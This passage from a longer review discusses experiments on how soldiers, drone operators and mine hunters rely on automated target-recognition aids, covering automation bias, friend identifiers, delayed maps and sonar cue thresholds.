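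The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on two of every 12 trials, about 17%, for the other half. On those trials the object was not in the room, so the correct answer was "not present", but the arrow pointed to a similar object that differed in, for example, colour and shape. The experimenters had warned the second group that the cues might be unreliable and had shown them how to report a missing object.

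A wrong arrow here is a false alarm, so the experiment mainly tests compliance. Students answered about ten seconds faster with the arrow than with no cue. They were correct 89% of the time when the arrow was right, 65% with no cue, and only 13% when the arrow was wrong (about seven of 56 trials). They did about as badly when the map was wrong. With the picture, they were correct 80% of the time when the object was present and 43% when only the look-alike was there, but they answered more slowly than with no cue.

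Warden and colleagues call this automation bias, which means following an aid's advice without checking it properly against the raw scene. The students checked the arrows to some extent, since they took longer to answer when the arrow was wrong, but this hardly helped them. They rejected about 11% of the right arrows and 13% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1 for telling the two apart. They would have scored higher by following the arrow every time, since it was right on 83% of trials and they were right on about 76%.

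Memory probably explains much of the failure. The students with the arrow had to compare an object with a picture they had last seen several seconds earlier, while those who still had the picture could compare the two directly. A soldier who knows what an enemy tank looks like doesn't depend on a five-second glimpse, so the 13% may overstate how often trained people would follow a wrong cue. A more realistic comparison would be a search for one particular vehicle among others that resemble it.

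### Why the search stops

The experiments suggest that a cue can make someone overlook a target, first by directing where the person looks. Without a cue, the scouts in the 1998 experiment tended to turn clockwise, from the centre wall to the right, and were slowest to find targets on the left. When a mine was cued, the wall it was on no longer affected how quickly they found it. The scouts also followed the arrow over their instructions, even though they knew that the device mattered most.

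Once the marked target is in view, the search tends to end. Warden and colleagues use a standard model in which a person inspects objects one at a time and finds the target, on average, halfway through:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect one and reject it, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. They estimate T at about 0.4 seconds, so an unaided search through 48 objects takes about 9.6 seconds plus a. A correct cue leaves only one object to inspect, which takes 0.4 seconds plus a.

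However, a person must inspect every object to make sure that the scene contains no other targets. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) gives the time for this search as a + nT, or about 19 seconds plus a for 48 objects. A cue cannot shorten this search, because the person still has to look at everything it leaves unmarked. Soldiers who keep looking for other threats after they find the marked target therefore lose most of the time the cue saved them.

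People who read medical images can stop searching too early for a similar reason. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) cites studies in which software that marked suspicious areas led them to do so, especially when the disease was rare.

The last step is to treat the unmarked part of the scene as clear. This is reliance in Meyer's sense, and it usually does no harm. Nine in ten trials in the 1998 experiment had no nuclear device, so a participant who reported the tank and moved on rarely missed anything. The tank gunners who overlooked more civilians when they had a perfect aid for finding enemies may have done the same. But there is less evidence for this step than for the others. The headset experiments recorded what people reported, not what they believed about the unmarked ground. Some participants may have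 stopped searching because they had completed the task, without drawing any conclusion about the rest of the scene.

Researchers call this narrowing of attention attentional tunnelling. Warden uses the definition from Wickens (2005), which is staying on one source of information or task for longer than is optimal and so failing to notice something else. A person who stops searching after finding a target does not necessarily meet this definition, because stopping may have been a sensible choice that turned out badly.

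Newer experiments have found weaker evidence of tunnelling than the 1998 study. In her dissertation, Warden ran three experiments, one on a wide desktop display, one with a headset and one in moving virtual reality. Participants looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. The cues made searches faster, and people again followed wrong ones, but she found only "a trend" towards missing the uncued target.

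### Boxes and glows around approaching soldiers

In a 2022 experiment, the Army's Soldier Center in Massachusetts looked for tunnelling in a task closer to guard duty. Forty active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded a checkpoint. On each trial a man in uniform walked towards them, and they had to decide from his camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass. Some men wore a pure friendly or enemy pattern, and others wore a blend of the two. The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared at one of four windows.

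Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching man, 24 with a soft yellow glow around him, and 24 with no marker. The markers did not indicate whether he was a friend or an enemy. When markers were shown, the simulated aid always marked him, but it also had a one-in-three chance of marking each civilian in the street. Three or four false markers were usually in view, so about one marker in four or five was on the approaching man.

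Neither marker significantly changed how often soldiers misidentified the approaching man or how quickly they first looked at him. With the box, they let him come within 25 metres before deciding, compared with about 28 metres with no marker, a difference that Gardony and colleagues consider slight. Soldiers reported the civilian at the window 87.5% of the time, and neither marker had a clear effect on this. The only hint of tunnelling came with the glow, where soldiers reported the civilian 90% of the time when he appeared after a random delay, but 81% when he appeared only while they were looking at the approaching man.

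The glow was meant to be the less distracting marker and had worked well in earlier tests with still images. In a moving scene it may have flickered, and several soldiers complained of eye discomfort. They found it more frustrating than having no marker, and they spent more time looking at the surroundings.

The experiment was unlikely to produce attentional tunnelling. The civilian came into view on about 80% of trials, always at one of the same four windows, and kept moving slightly. In the 1998 study, the uncued target appeared on only a tenth of trials. The approaching man also came from one of only four places, so soldiers hardly needed a marker to find him. People may keep looking for an unmarked target when they expect one, whatever the marker looks like.

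### Leaning on the aid at a distance

The team later made the task more urgent in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) by giving soldiers points for good performance and adding a small chance that the approaching enemy would shoot first. They also stopped the civilian at the window from moving. Average decision time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3, and errors on the clearest camouflage patterns rose from about 7% to 27%.

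The approaching man always had a box around him. In two of the three blocks, a display above the box also estimated how likely he was to be an enemy, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed continuously and became more accurate as he came closer. Gardony and colleagues expected it to improve decisions, but there was little evidence that it changed the overall error rate. The estimate did seem to change which errors soldiers made, most clearly for distant men. The table gives the share of "enemy" and "friend" answers that were wrong.

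| Clearest patterns | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man started 50 m away, soldier answered "enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Man started 50 m away, soldier answered "friend" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| Man started 75 m away, soldier answered "enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| Man started 75 m away, soldier answered "friend" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers seem to have been cautious about calling a man an enemy, and their "enemy" answers were wrong less often than their "friend" answers. The experimenters attribute this to military training, which teaches soldiers to avoid friendly fire. When the display showed a threat estimate, the caution disappeared for men who started farther away. At least a third of the "enemy" answers about these men were wrong, and each of those errors would have meant shooting a comrade.

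The experimenters conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the man well. If so, they relied on it most when it was least accurate, because the estimate improved only as he approached. The same problem arises with markers on distant vehicles, which people are less able to check for themselves.

The study did not measure trust directly, and the analysis included only 29 soldiers. The published comparisons are between "enemy" and "friend" answers with each display, so they don't directly test whether the displays differed. The range given for the 39% of wrong "enemy" answers with the bar is 1% to 22%, which seems to be a misprint. A programming error added a variable delay of about a second to response times for the men who started farther away, so the researchers could not tell whether the estimate made soldiers decide faster.

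### Why other people searched harder

In the 2007 Illinois experiment, students with a miss-prone gauge aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, but the scouts in 1998 overlooked almost half of the devices near a cued tank. If the tank gunners with a miss-prone aid found both of the enemies it marked on each drive, they did no better than the scouts.

| | Gauge aid (2007) | Tank gunner's aid (2008) | Headset cue (1998) |
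|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the aid left out | 32 of 40 failures | 8 of 10 enemies per drive | Every soldier, half of the mines and every device, but devices appeared on only 10% of trials |
| What participants knew | The kind of error to expect, and the right answer after each trial | That the aid was unreliable | That the device had priority |
| Other work | Keeping a ball on a target | Controlling a robot and answering questions | Jamming an enemy's radio tracking |
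| Unmarked targets found | 95% | About 44% | 53% of the devices near a cued tank |

The frequency of misses probably explains part of the difference. The gauge aid missed so many failures that nobody could sensibly assume all was well when it gave no alarm. The scouts' aid gave no cue on about half of the trials, but when it did mark a tank, a device was seldom nearby. The scouts therefore had little reason to keep searching after they found a marked tank.

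But frequent misses and a warning did not make the gunners as watchful as the gauge students. The gunners had more work to do and apparently got no feedback about the enemies they missed. A camouflaged or distant soldier may also be harder to see than an abnormal gauge reading, even for someone who is looking carefully. The students Warden and colleagues warned also followed wrong arrows, which suggests that a general warning that an aid may be wrong has limited value.

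Even the students who watched the gauge closely did worse at keeping the ball on target as a result. If they had been as busy as the gunners, they might also have missed more failures.

This explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways. Warden and colleagues recommend testing headset cues at several levels of reliability. Such a test would also need to vary workload and feedback to show which factor keeps people searching.

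Conditions in the field would probably be closer to those of a scout with a cued tank than to those of the gauge experiment. Targets are rare, so almost all the ground an aid leaves unmarked has no target, even if the aid's threshold is strict. A soldier would seldom have a reason to doubt the aid and might never learn about the targets it missed. Fear of an ambush could still keep him searching, but these experiments did not test that, because none put participants in real danger.

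A strict threshold also makes it more likely that a marked enemy will appear beside an unmarked one. If two enemies are close together and the aid detects each independently, a strict setting with a hit rate of 73% would mark exactly one of them 39% of the time. A lenient setting with a hit rate of 95% would do so less than 10% of the time, leaving fewer unmarked enemies for a soldier to overlook after finding the first. But the lenient setting would also put more markers on rocks and bystanders, and these false markers could draw a soldier's attention away from an unmarked enemy.

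## Rifle aids that answer "friend" or "unknown"

The soldiers at the simulated checkpoint had to tell friend from enemy by camouflage, and they often got it wrong when the man was far away. Some armies have tried equipment that recognises friends. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes one such system. When the soldier aims, a unit on his rifle (the interrogator) sends a laser query. If the query reaches a comrade, a transponder on the comrade's helmet decodes it and replies, and the soldier's device shows "friend". If no reply arrives, the target is "unknown".

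These rifle aids are meant to prevent friendly fire. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, cite estimates that friendly fire caused 10% to 15% of casualties in the two world wars. They expect the risk to be greater now, partly because weapons reach further and soldiers can fire on a target before they can identify it.

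Nearly all of the interrogator's errors are failures to recognize a friend, which are called misses in a friend identifier. It answers "friend" for an enemy only if he has a working transponder, perhaps a captured one. But it answers "unknown" for a comrade whose transponder is broken, switched off or hidden from the laser, and for an allied soldier whose army never bought the system. A lower threshold would make the device accept weaker replies, which might help in dust or rain, but it can't help a soldier who sends no reply. Misses, the dangerous error, are therefore largely beyond the designer's control.

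### What "unknown" tells the soldier

The share of people marked "unknown" who are hostile depends on who is in the area. The table shows this for three invented scenes of 100 people each, assuming the device gets a reply from 90% of friendly soldiers.

| People in the scene | "Unknown" answers | Hostile | Friendly soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friendly soldiers, 50 enemies | 55 | 91% | 9% |
| 80 friendly soldiers, 10 enemies, 10 civilians | 28 | 36% | 29% |
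| 20 friendly soldiers, 5 enemies, 75 civilians | 82 | 6% | 2% |

In general, the chance that an "unknown" person is hostile is

h / (h + c + mf)

where h, c and f are the shares of enemies, civilians and friendly soldiers in the scene, and m is the share of friendly soldiers who fail to reply. The device performs identically in all three scenes, since m is always 10%. Yet "unknown" nearly always means an enemy in the first scene and hardly ever does in the third. In the second, a soldier who shot at every "unknown" figure would hit almost as many comrades as enemies.

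### Misuse and disuse

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on an aid more than they should, and disuse when they reject help that would have improved their decisions. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) tested for both by showing 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and asking whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

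The aid in that experiment detected people but did not identify friends, so the result bears only indirectly on the interrogator. Misuse is hard to measure from errors, because a student who agrees when the aid wrongly reports that a slide is empty may have followed the aid, or may have looked carefully and seen nobody. The Canadian project's researchers found that earlier studies had not clearly defined reliance, and they developed a measure based on the shooter's own cutoff.

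Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this measure in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, sometimes without an aid and sometimes with one that answered "friend" or "unknown". "Friend" was always right, while "unknown" was right 67% of the time with one version of the aid and 80% with the other. Every participant used both versions, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable each was.

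If half of the figures are enemies and none are civilians, 67% corresponds to an aid that fails to recognise half of the friendly soldiers, and 80% to one that fails to recognise a quarter of them. Both aids are much worse than the invented one in the table.

The method compares each person's cutoff with the best possible one. As in the first section's account of a soldier and an aid, the shooter weighs how strongly the figure's appearance favours "enemy" over "friend". After an "unknown", the shooter should fire when that ratio exceeds

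(chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

If the two errors are equally serious, the ratio must exceed 0.5 with the 67% aid and 0.25 with the 80% aid. Without an aid, and with equal numbers of friends and enemies, it must exceed 1. The researchers measured reliance as the change in cutoff between the unaided and aided conditions. A change larger than optimal is over-reliance, and a smaller one is under-reliance.

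Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their cutoffs more appropriately than those who did not know it. According to Bryant, people had difficulty estimating it themselves. This is understandable, because the aid's mistakes are hard to count. A shooter who fires at a comrade the aid labeled "unknown" may learn of the mistake, but one who correctly holds fire has to keep a tally of how many "unknown" figures turned out to be friends.

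The optimum also depends on how bad each error is, and it would be strange for a real army to treat the two errors as equally bad, as this example does. If shooting a comrade is five times as bad as letting an enemy go, the two ratios become 2.5 and 1.25. The soldier should then shoot only if the figure looks more like an enemy than a friend, even after the better aid has returned "unknown". A soldier could therefore understand the aid's reliability perfectly and still fire too readily because he gave too little weight to the harm of shooting a comrade.

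### Does trust explain it?

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how reliable they believed the aid to be and how much they trusted it. People who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief in the aid's reliability was not clearly correlated with reliance. The researchers concluded that people's beliefs about the aid's reliability affect their reliance on it only through trust.

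A sample of 24 people is too small to establish that belief affects reliance only through trust. If it did, and if belief and trust had a correlation of 0.5 and so did trust and reliance, the correlation between belief and reliance would be about 0.25. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. The lack of a significant correlation between belief and reliance therefore fits the researchers' account, but it would also fit a modest direct influence of belief.

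Chancey and Handley found that trust mattered for responses to alerts but not to silence, which seems at odds with the link between trust and reliance. But Chancey expected trust to matter less during silence because silence requires no decision. A soldier who has just aimed at someone and got "unknown" must decide whether to shoot, and either decision may lead to a death on his own side.

### A number that goes out of date

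The experiment supports telling soldiers how often "unknown" is right, as Du and colleagues' drone experiment did. Researchers have also tried telling naval mine hunters their aid's false alarm rate. But for a friend identifier, how often "unknown" is right changes from place to place. If one person in ten is an enemy and the rest are friendly soldiers, an "unknown" from the 80% aid means an enemy 31% of the time. A soldier who remembered "80%" from training would greatly overestimate the chance that the target was an enemy.

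The share of friendly soldiers who fail to reply is more stable, and an army could measure it in exercises. But Du and colleagues' participants used this kind of figure less well because they had to combine it with the base rate themselves. Soldiers can more easily use a figure that already includes the base rate, but that figure is valid only for a particular mix of people. Training with several different mixes might help, although Wang and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

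### Showing the reliability in the sight

In a second experiment, the Canadian researchers varied how the soldier activated the aid and what form its feedback took. These features affected participants' trust in the aid, but generally not their reliance on it. The researchers concluded that a manually operated device should confirm that it has been activated. Otherwise, a soldier who sees no "friend" light may not know whether the target failed to reply or the device never sent the query.

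They also proposed three ways to show how reliable the feedback was. One was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and the other two displayed reliability as a proportion, either continuously or in segments. In *Human Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2009) tested the graphic and the continuous display, showing each either as part of the aid's answer or separately from it.

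The degrading graphic increased participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell friends from enemies. Combining the reliability with the answer made their reliance more appropriate, moving their cutoff closer to where it should have been. A soldier about to shoot may not take the extra look that a separate gauge requires.

These displays require a value for the device's current reliability. In a simulation the experimenters set it, but in the field the device would need an estimate of how many of the people nearby were hostile. A network that reports the positions of friendly troops could supply part of that estimate, but it could not count the enemies or the civilians.

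### A map that is ten seconds late

Such a network, called blue-force tracking, can also serve as an identification aid. The soldier checks a map of friendly positions instead of querying one person, and anyone standing where the map shows nobody is probably not a friend. Bryant and Smith compared a simulated hand-held map with a rifle-mounted interrogator that lit a blue lamp for a friend. The 24 participants took the role of an infantry soldier and tried to shoot only enemies. With either aid, they shot fewer friends and hit more of the enemies than without one, although they hit most of the enemies in every condition. Neither aid was better overall.

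The aids affected participants' cutoffs for shooting differently. People leaned towards holding fire with no aid or with the interrogator, but towards shooting with the map. Perhaps a map that showed every friend made them feel it was safe to fire at anyone who wasn't on it.

In the second experiment, another 24 participants used the map alone, and in two of the four conditions it showed friendly positions ten seconds late. Participants still hit about as many enemies, but they shot significantly more friends and leaned strongly towards shooting. Telling them about the delay made no difference.

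This is a failure of reliance, because a comrade who has moved in the last ten seconds is standing where the map shows nobody. It also shows that telling soldiers about an aid's limitations doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues' participants made better decisions when they knew the aid's reliability, but Bryant and Smith's did not when they knew about the delay. One difference is that a shooter can use a reliability percentage directly to decide how far to discount "unknown", but has to convert a ten-second delay into a guess about where each comrade might have walked, with a possible enemy in view. The display could do that conversion by drawing a circle around each position that grows as the data ages, but Bryant and Smith didn't test this.

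In an earlier experiment, reported in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), friendly or enemy figures sometimes had misleading features of appearance or behaviour. People seemed to raise their cutoff for shooting sharply when friends had uncertain features and to lower it slightly when enemies did. They hit fewer enemies as a result, but did not shoot more friends. (Bryant's summary of the project, published four months earlier, reported instead that they shot more friends when the friends' features were uncertain.) If the later account is right, shooters become careful when they can see that friends may look like enemies, but a late map gives them no visible sign of this.

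### A detector that favours one answer

Friend-only systems leave soldiers with many unknowns, so the Canadian laboratory and the University of Toronto also studied detectors that analyse the scene and need no transponder. Motherboard, a technology news site, described the work and quoted Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson, two of the researchers behind the interrogator experiments. Participants stood surrounded by screens and aimed a modified rifle at moving, hard-to-identify targets. Yellow boxes in the sight marked some of the objects. The detector was hypothetical, so the experimenters could set it to detect friends more readily than enemies. Before the test they told participants how reliable it was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian.

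Hollands reported that participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias, and that detection was much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

The first result is good news if the boxes had no labels, because a participant who knew the detector's bias could then learn from both boxed and unboxed figures. Suppose there are equal numbers of friends and enemies, and the detector boxes 90% of friends and 60% of enemies. A boxed figure is then a friend 60% of the time, and an unboxed one is an enemy 80% of the time. But if the detector labelled figures as friend or enemy, a bias towards "enemy" would make each "enemy" label weaker evidence, and a rational participant would discount it. Someone who moved towards "enemy" on learning of the bias would be adding their own error to the machine's. The article describes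 boxes but mentions no labels, which suggests there were none.

The second result concerns detection, which is only the first step in deciding whether to shoot. An aid that helps people notice more figures could still lead them to shoot more comrades or civilians. The published remarks include no error rates, so they don't show whether this happens.

Jamieson concluded that designers need not make such aids perfect and could put effort into telling soldiers how reliable they are. He said the team worked backwards from the soldier to the specification because reliability is sensitive information and people are unwilling to disclose how well their systems work. That unwillingness is an obstacle to his proposal, since an army can't tell its soldiers a reliability figure it doesn't have.

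### Image analysts and drone operators

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers in simple simulations, but two smaller studies tested people who do the job. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), working with the Israeli Air Force, studied 12 expert analysts of radar images who used an ATR system. When the system was more reliable, the analysts found more of the targets but also marked more objects that were not targets. Both rates fell when it was less reliable.

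The researchers concluded that the system's reliability mainly changed the analysts' cutoff and not their ability to separate targets from other objects. A more reliable system made them more willing to mark targets, but by the square-root formula for a person and an aid, it should also have improved their ability. If other experts behave the same way, a more reliable recogniser could put more false targets into their reports. With 12 analysts, though, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in ability.

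In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), the US Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 22 Army drone operators. All were sergeants or staff sergeants qualified on the Shadow or Gray Eagle drone, with an average of about six years' experience. In the Army's simulator, each spent an hour controlling the camera of a Gray Eagle circling at 10,000 feet. Their main task was to find one important person in an area crowded with civilians. They also had to try out a new target identification system that reported the grid positions of enemy armoured personnel carriers. Before each alert disappeared, they had to look at the position and report whether a vehicle was there.

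Eleven operators had a system with 90% accuracy and 10% false positives, and the other 11 had one with 70% accuracy and 30% false positives. The experimenters counted an alert with no vehicle as a false positive, so the test varied how often alerts were wrong and did not compare false alarms with misses.

Operators rated their trust on two standard questionnaires, and neither showed a difference between the groups. (The report gives one test statistic as 3.0 with a probability of 0.77. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 0.30 would give that probability.) Two individual questions did show a difference. The group with the better system agreed more strongly that the system analysed problems consistently, and that when uncertain they believed it rather than themselves. However, these tests were one-tailed, which means they counted only differences in the expected direction and so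 reached significance more easily. There were also many questions, and some would differ by chance.

Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 operators and expected a large effect of one standard deviation. The pandemic cut recruitment to 11 people in each group, and they found a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant on an ordinary two-tailed test. The study therefore can't show that experienced operators ignore an aid's reliability, only that reliability's effect on these questionnaires was not obviously large.

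Fatigue seemed to matter more. The operators took part in the evening, after a duty day of over 12 hours. The most tired trusted the better system 5.02 points more than the worse one, compared with 1.38 points for the moderately tired and 0.41 for the least tired. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which sleep-deprived people were also more sensitive to an aid's failures. They suggest that tired people save effort and would rather drop the extra task of checking a poor aid.

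That result comes from 22 people divided into six groups, with fewer than four in each on average. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so the system itself may have affected the ratings. An hour of false alerts could both tire operators and make them distrust the aid.

The laboratory recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggested targets but published only what they said about trust. In the Fort Belvoir search for tanks, people trusted two kinds of marker about equally but performed very differently with them, so the laboratory's similar trust ratings don't show that its operators treated the two systems alike.

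## Naval mine hunting with sonar cues

Naval mine hunters have to judge from sonar images of the seabed, whereas a drone operator who doubts an alert can often zoom in to see whether a vehicle is there. In a sonar image, a mine appears as a bright patch with an acoustic shadow behind it, but a rock, a tyre or a fish trap can look much the same. Ships or unmanned underwater vehicles scan the bottom, and operators then scroll through the images. Mines are so rare that operators often finish a set of images without finding one, according to Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

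To speed up the search, ATR software marks objects that resemble mines. The software company SeeByte says on its product page, *ATR System*, that it has supplied such software to the American, British, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies. The page is advertising and gives no figures for how well the software works or how much crews use it.

### Why the threshold is low

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, explain that mine-hunting aids typically run with a low threshold to reduce the risk of missing a mine. Navies keep the exact settings secret. The reason for the choice is that a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false cue costs an operator a few seconds of inspection. If q is the probability that a particular object is a mine, given its score, the aid should mark the object whenever

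q × (cost of a missed mine) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false cue)

If missing a mine is 10,000 times as bad as giving a false cue, the aid should mark every object with more than about one chance in 10,000 of being a mine. That setting would be right even if most of the markers were false.

The aid in Knocton and colleagues' experiment had two thresholds, which give an idea of the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. Suppose a survey picks up 100,000 objects, of which 100 are mines. With the higher threshold (78% hits, 12% false alarms), the aid would mark 78 mines and about 12,000 harmless objects. With the lower one (90% hits, 24% false alarms), it would mark 90 mines and about 24,000 harmless objects. The lower threshold finds 12 more mines, with about 1,000 extra false cues for each. If an operator spends ten seconds on a cue, that is nearly three hours of work per extra mine, which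 costs much less than a ship.

Designers can also combine several lenient filters to remove much of the clutter while keeping the hit rate high. Route Fifty's *The cyborg approach to spotting mines at sea* (2015) describes a system designed to keep 99.5% of true targets and halve the false positives at each filtering pass. If every pass worked as planned, ten passes would keep about 95% of the mines and only about one in 1,000 of the false positives. This estimate is optimistic because the harmless objects that survive the early passes are the ones that look most like mines. In the same project, people viewed the filtered images for 0.2 seconds each while electrodes recorded their brain activity. They detected mines faster this way than by searching all the images, and some did better than the software alone.

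Whether a low threshold is worthwhile depends on how operators respond to the cues. The argument for it assumes that they accept every marker on a real mine. If thousands of false cues lead them to dismiss cues, they may miss the 12 extra mines that the low threshold marks. A false cue also takes far more than ten seconds to deal with if the operator believes it, because the navy must then send something to inspect the object.

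### Seventy students and one aid at two settings

Knocton and colleagues, from Dalhousie University and Canada's defence research agency, asked 70 students to act as naval commanders about to sail into uncharted waters. The students looked at real images of the seabed to which the researchers had added synthetic mines. For each image they clicked either on the spot where they saw a mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE". After a training block with feedback, they did two blocks of 50 images without an aid and two blocks of 100 with one, all without feedback. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images in every block contained a mine.

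| Per 100 images | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| NPV | 80% | 88% |

Both versions made 17 errors, so they were 83% reliable, and both had a d′ of about 2.0. Unlike the Fort Belvoir search for tanks, the experiment therefore compared what could be two settings of the same detector. Every student used both versions. Before each aided block, the researchers told half of the students how often to expect a false alarm.

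The students were right on 70% of images in the first unaided block and 84% in the second. With the aid, they were right on 81% at the higher threshold and 82% at the lower one. Knocton and colleagues compared the aided blocks with the second unaided block, because the lower score in the first was mostly due to the students still learning. In this comparison, the aid did not help. A student who had always followed it would have scored 83%.

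The students had room to improve with the aid. A person who favours neither answer and is right 84% of the time has a d′ of about 2.0, the same as the aid. By the square-root formula, the two together could have reached a d′ of about 2.8, or 92% correct. That maximum would be lower if the students and the aid made mistakes on the same blurred images, but the students gained nothing from the aid.

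The order of the blocks may have hidden a small benefit from the aid. During the second unaided block, the researchers told the students that the aid was being recalibrated, which suggests that this block came between the two aided ones. If so, the students saw half of the aided images with less practice than they had in that unaided block. Practice can't explain differences between the two thresholds, though, because the researchers varied the order of the thresholds.

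Knocton and colleagues also report that the students' d′ and confidence in their own ability were significantly lower with the low threshold than in the second unaided block. They advise designers to be careful with systems that give many false alarms. But neither d′ nor confidence differed significantly between the two thresholds, and accuracy differed by one percentage point. The experiment is better evidence that the aid didn't help than that the low threshold was worse than the high one.

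### What telling them changed

Students who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid modestly more than those who did not (p = 0.04). The false alarm rate itself had no significant effect on trust. The result was similar in the 2026 drone experiment when false alarms and misses were equally easy to see. In the mine experiment, both kinds of error were probably hard to see, since the students were novices and got no feedback. They may often have mistaken false alarms for mines.

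Information also affected how readily the students reported a mine. The researchers measured each student's cutoff on a scale where zero favours neither answer and a positive score leans towards "no mine". Uninformed students averaged 1.12 when the aid had the higher threshold and 1.01 when it had the lower one, so they reported mines more readily when the aid did. Informed students averaged 1.12 and 1.09, which did not differ significantly.

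Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed students were showing automation bias, but the same shift would also occur if they simply gave every marker the same weight. The aid marked 57 images in 100 with the lower threshold and 45 with the higher one, so these students would report more mines with the lower threshold. To keep a steady cutoff, the informed students must have discounted the markers slightly when more of them were false. Under Meyer's analysis, they should do this, because a marker was right 79% of the time with the lower threshold and 87% with the higher one.

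A navy may not want operators to keep a steady cutoff, however. Knocton and colleagues call the uninformed students' shift possibly undesirable because the share of images with a mine had not changed. But a navy lowers the aid's threshold to find more mines, and operators who become more sceptical in response undo part of the gain. They should give each cue less weight but still investigate it if a miss would be a disaster. They can't learn from information about the aid's errors how much weight to give to false alarms and misses.

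The students' scores suggest that they were much too reluctant to mark images for real mine hunting. Their accuracy of about 82% and cutoff score of about 1 imply that they marked only around two thirds of the mines and almost never marked an empty image. If this rough inference from group averages is right, the students rejected at least a quarter of the correct markers from the aid with the low threshold, which marked 90% of the mines. Their own d′ would also have been above 2.0, so they fell even further short of what they and the aid could have achieved together. The researchers had promised a bonus of 10 Canadian dollars to the top quarter of students, but a missed mine did not hurt a student's chances of winning it more than a false alarm did.

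The wording of the briefing is another problem. According to the published script, the researchers told informed students that the aid would give a false alarm on "24%" or "12%" of trials. Those were the rates for images without a mine, so the rates across all trials were half as large. The script also pairs the higher false alarm rate with the statement that the system may detect "fewer" mines, when it detected more. The paper may have swapped two words in the script. If the students heard the script as printed, it misled the informed group about the main advantage of a low threshold.

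Knocton and colleagues recommend testing PPV in future briefings instead, and a similar figure helped shooters with a rifle aid. But PPV depends on how many mines a stretch of seabed holds, which nobody knows in advance. In the invented survey of 100,000 objects, the PPV at the low threshold is about 0.4% rather than 79%, and an operator who learned that figure might stop looking at the markers. The experiment can't show whether operators would ignore markers under those conditions, because nearly four in five of its markers were right.

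### A second adviser

Mine hunters rarely work alone. In a later study, presented at a conference in 2023, researchers at Dalhousie gave participants a human adviser as well as an aid. They were responding to a concern in industry that operators often don't use mine recognisers. Fifty students each judged 340 sonar images. For each image, they gave their own answer, saw advice from the aid and from a "co-commander", and then gave a final answer.

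The co-commander was a member of the research team. Participants drew roles from a hat, but the draw was rigged so that they were always the lead commander. The co-commander then went to another room, supposedly to enter recommendations, but the computer generated all the advice. The co-commander's advice was wrong on 27% of images, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. The aid was wrong on 30.6% of images. For one group, it gave false alarms on 25% of images and misses on 5.6%, and for the other group these rates were reversed.

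The aid's false alarm rate again had no significant effect on trust in the aid, which fell in both groups over the session. But participants whose aid made fewer false alarms and more misses trusted the co-commander more, and their self-confidence rose from block to block. The other group's self-confidence did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that participants with the miss-prone aid found mines it had left unmarked and credited themselves, and that the co-commander also looked better than the aid when he or she pointed out such a mine. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid got no feedback, so they may have accepted many of its false cues as real and had no reason to think that they or the co-commander were outperforming it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The effect on trust in the co-commander only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the conference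 paper covers only ratings, leaving participants' decisions for a later publication.

Adding a second adviser may also lead operators to ignore both. When each adviser can answer only "mine" or "no mine" and the two disagree, one of them must agree with the operator, which gives the operator's first impression a two-to-one majority, however poor it was. A navy that adds a human colleague to check the software could therefore find that operators change their minds less often.

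### Trained operators on real seabed

The mine-hunting students had never seen a sonar image, whereas Smith and colleagues, at the US Naval Health Research Center in San Diego, tested active-duty personnel with formal training in detecting undersea threats. They analysed data from 36 of the 41 participants, because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake throughout the study, which lasted more than 24 hours.

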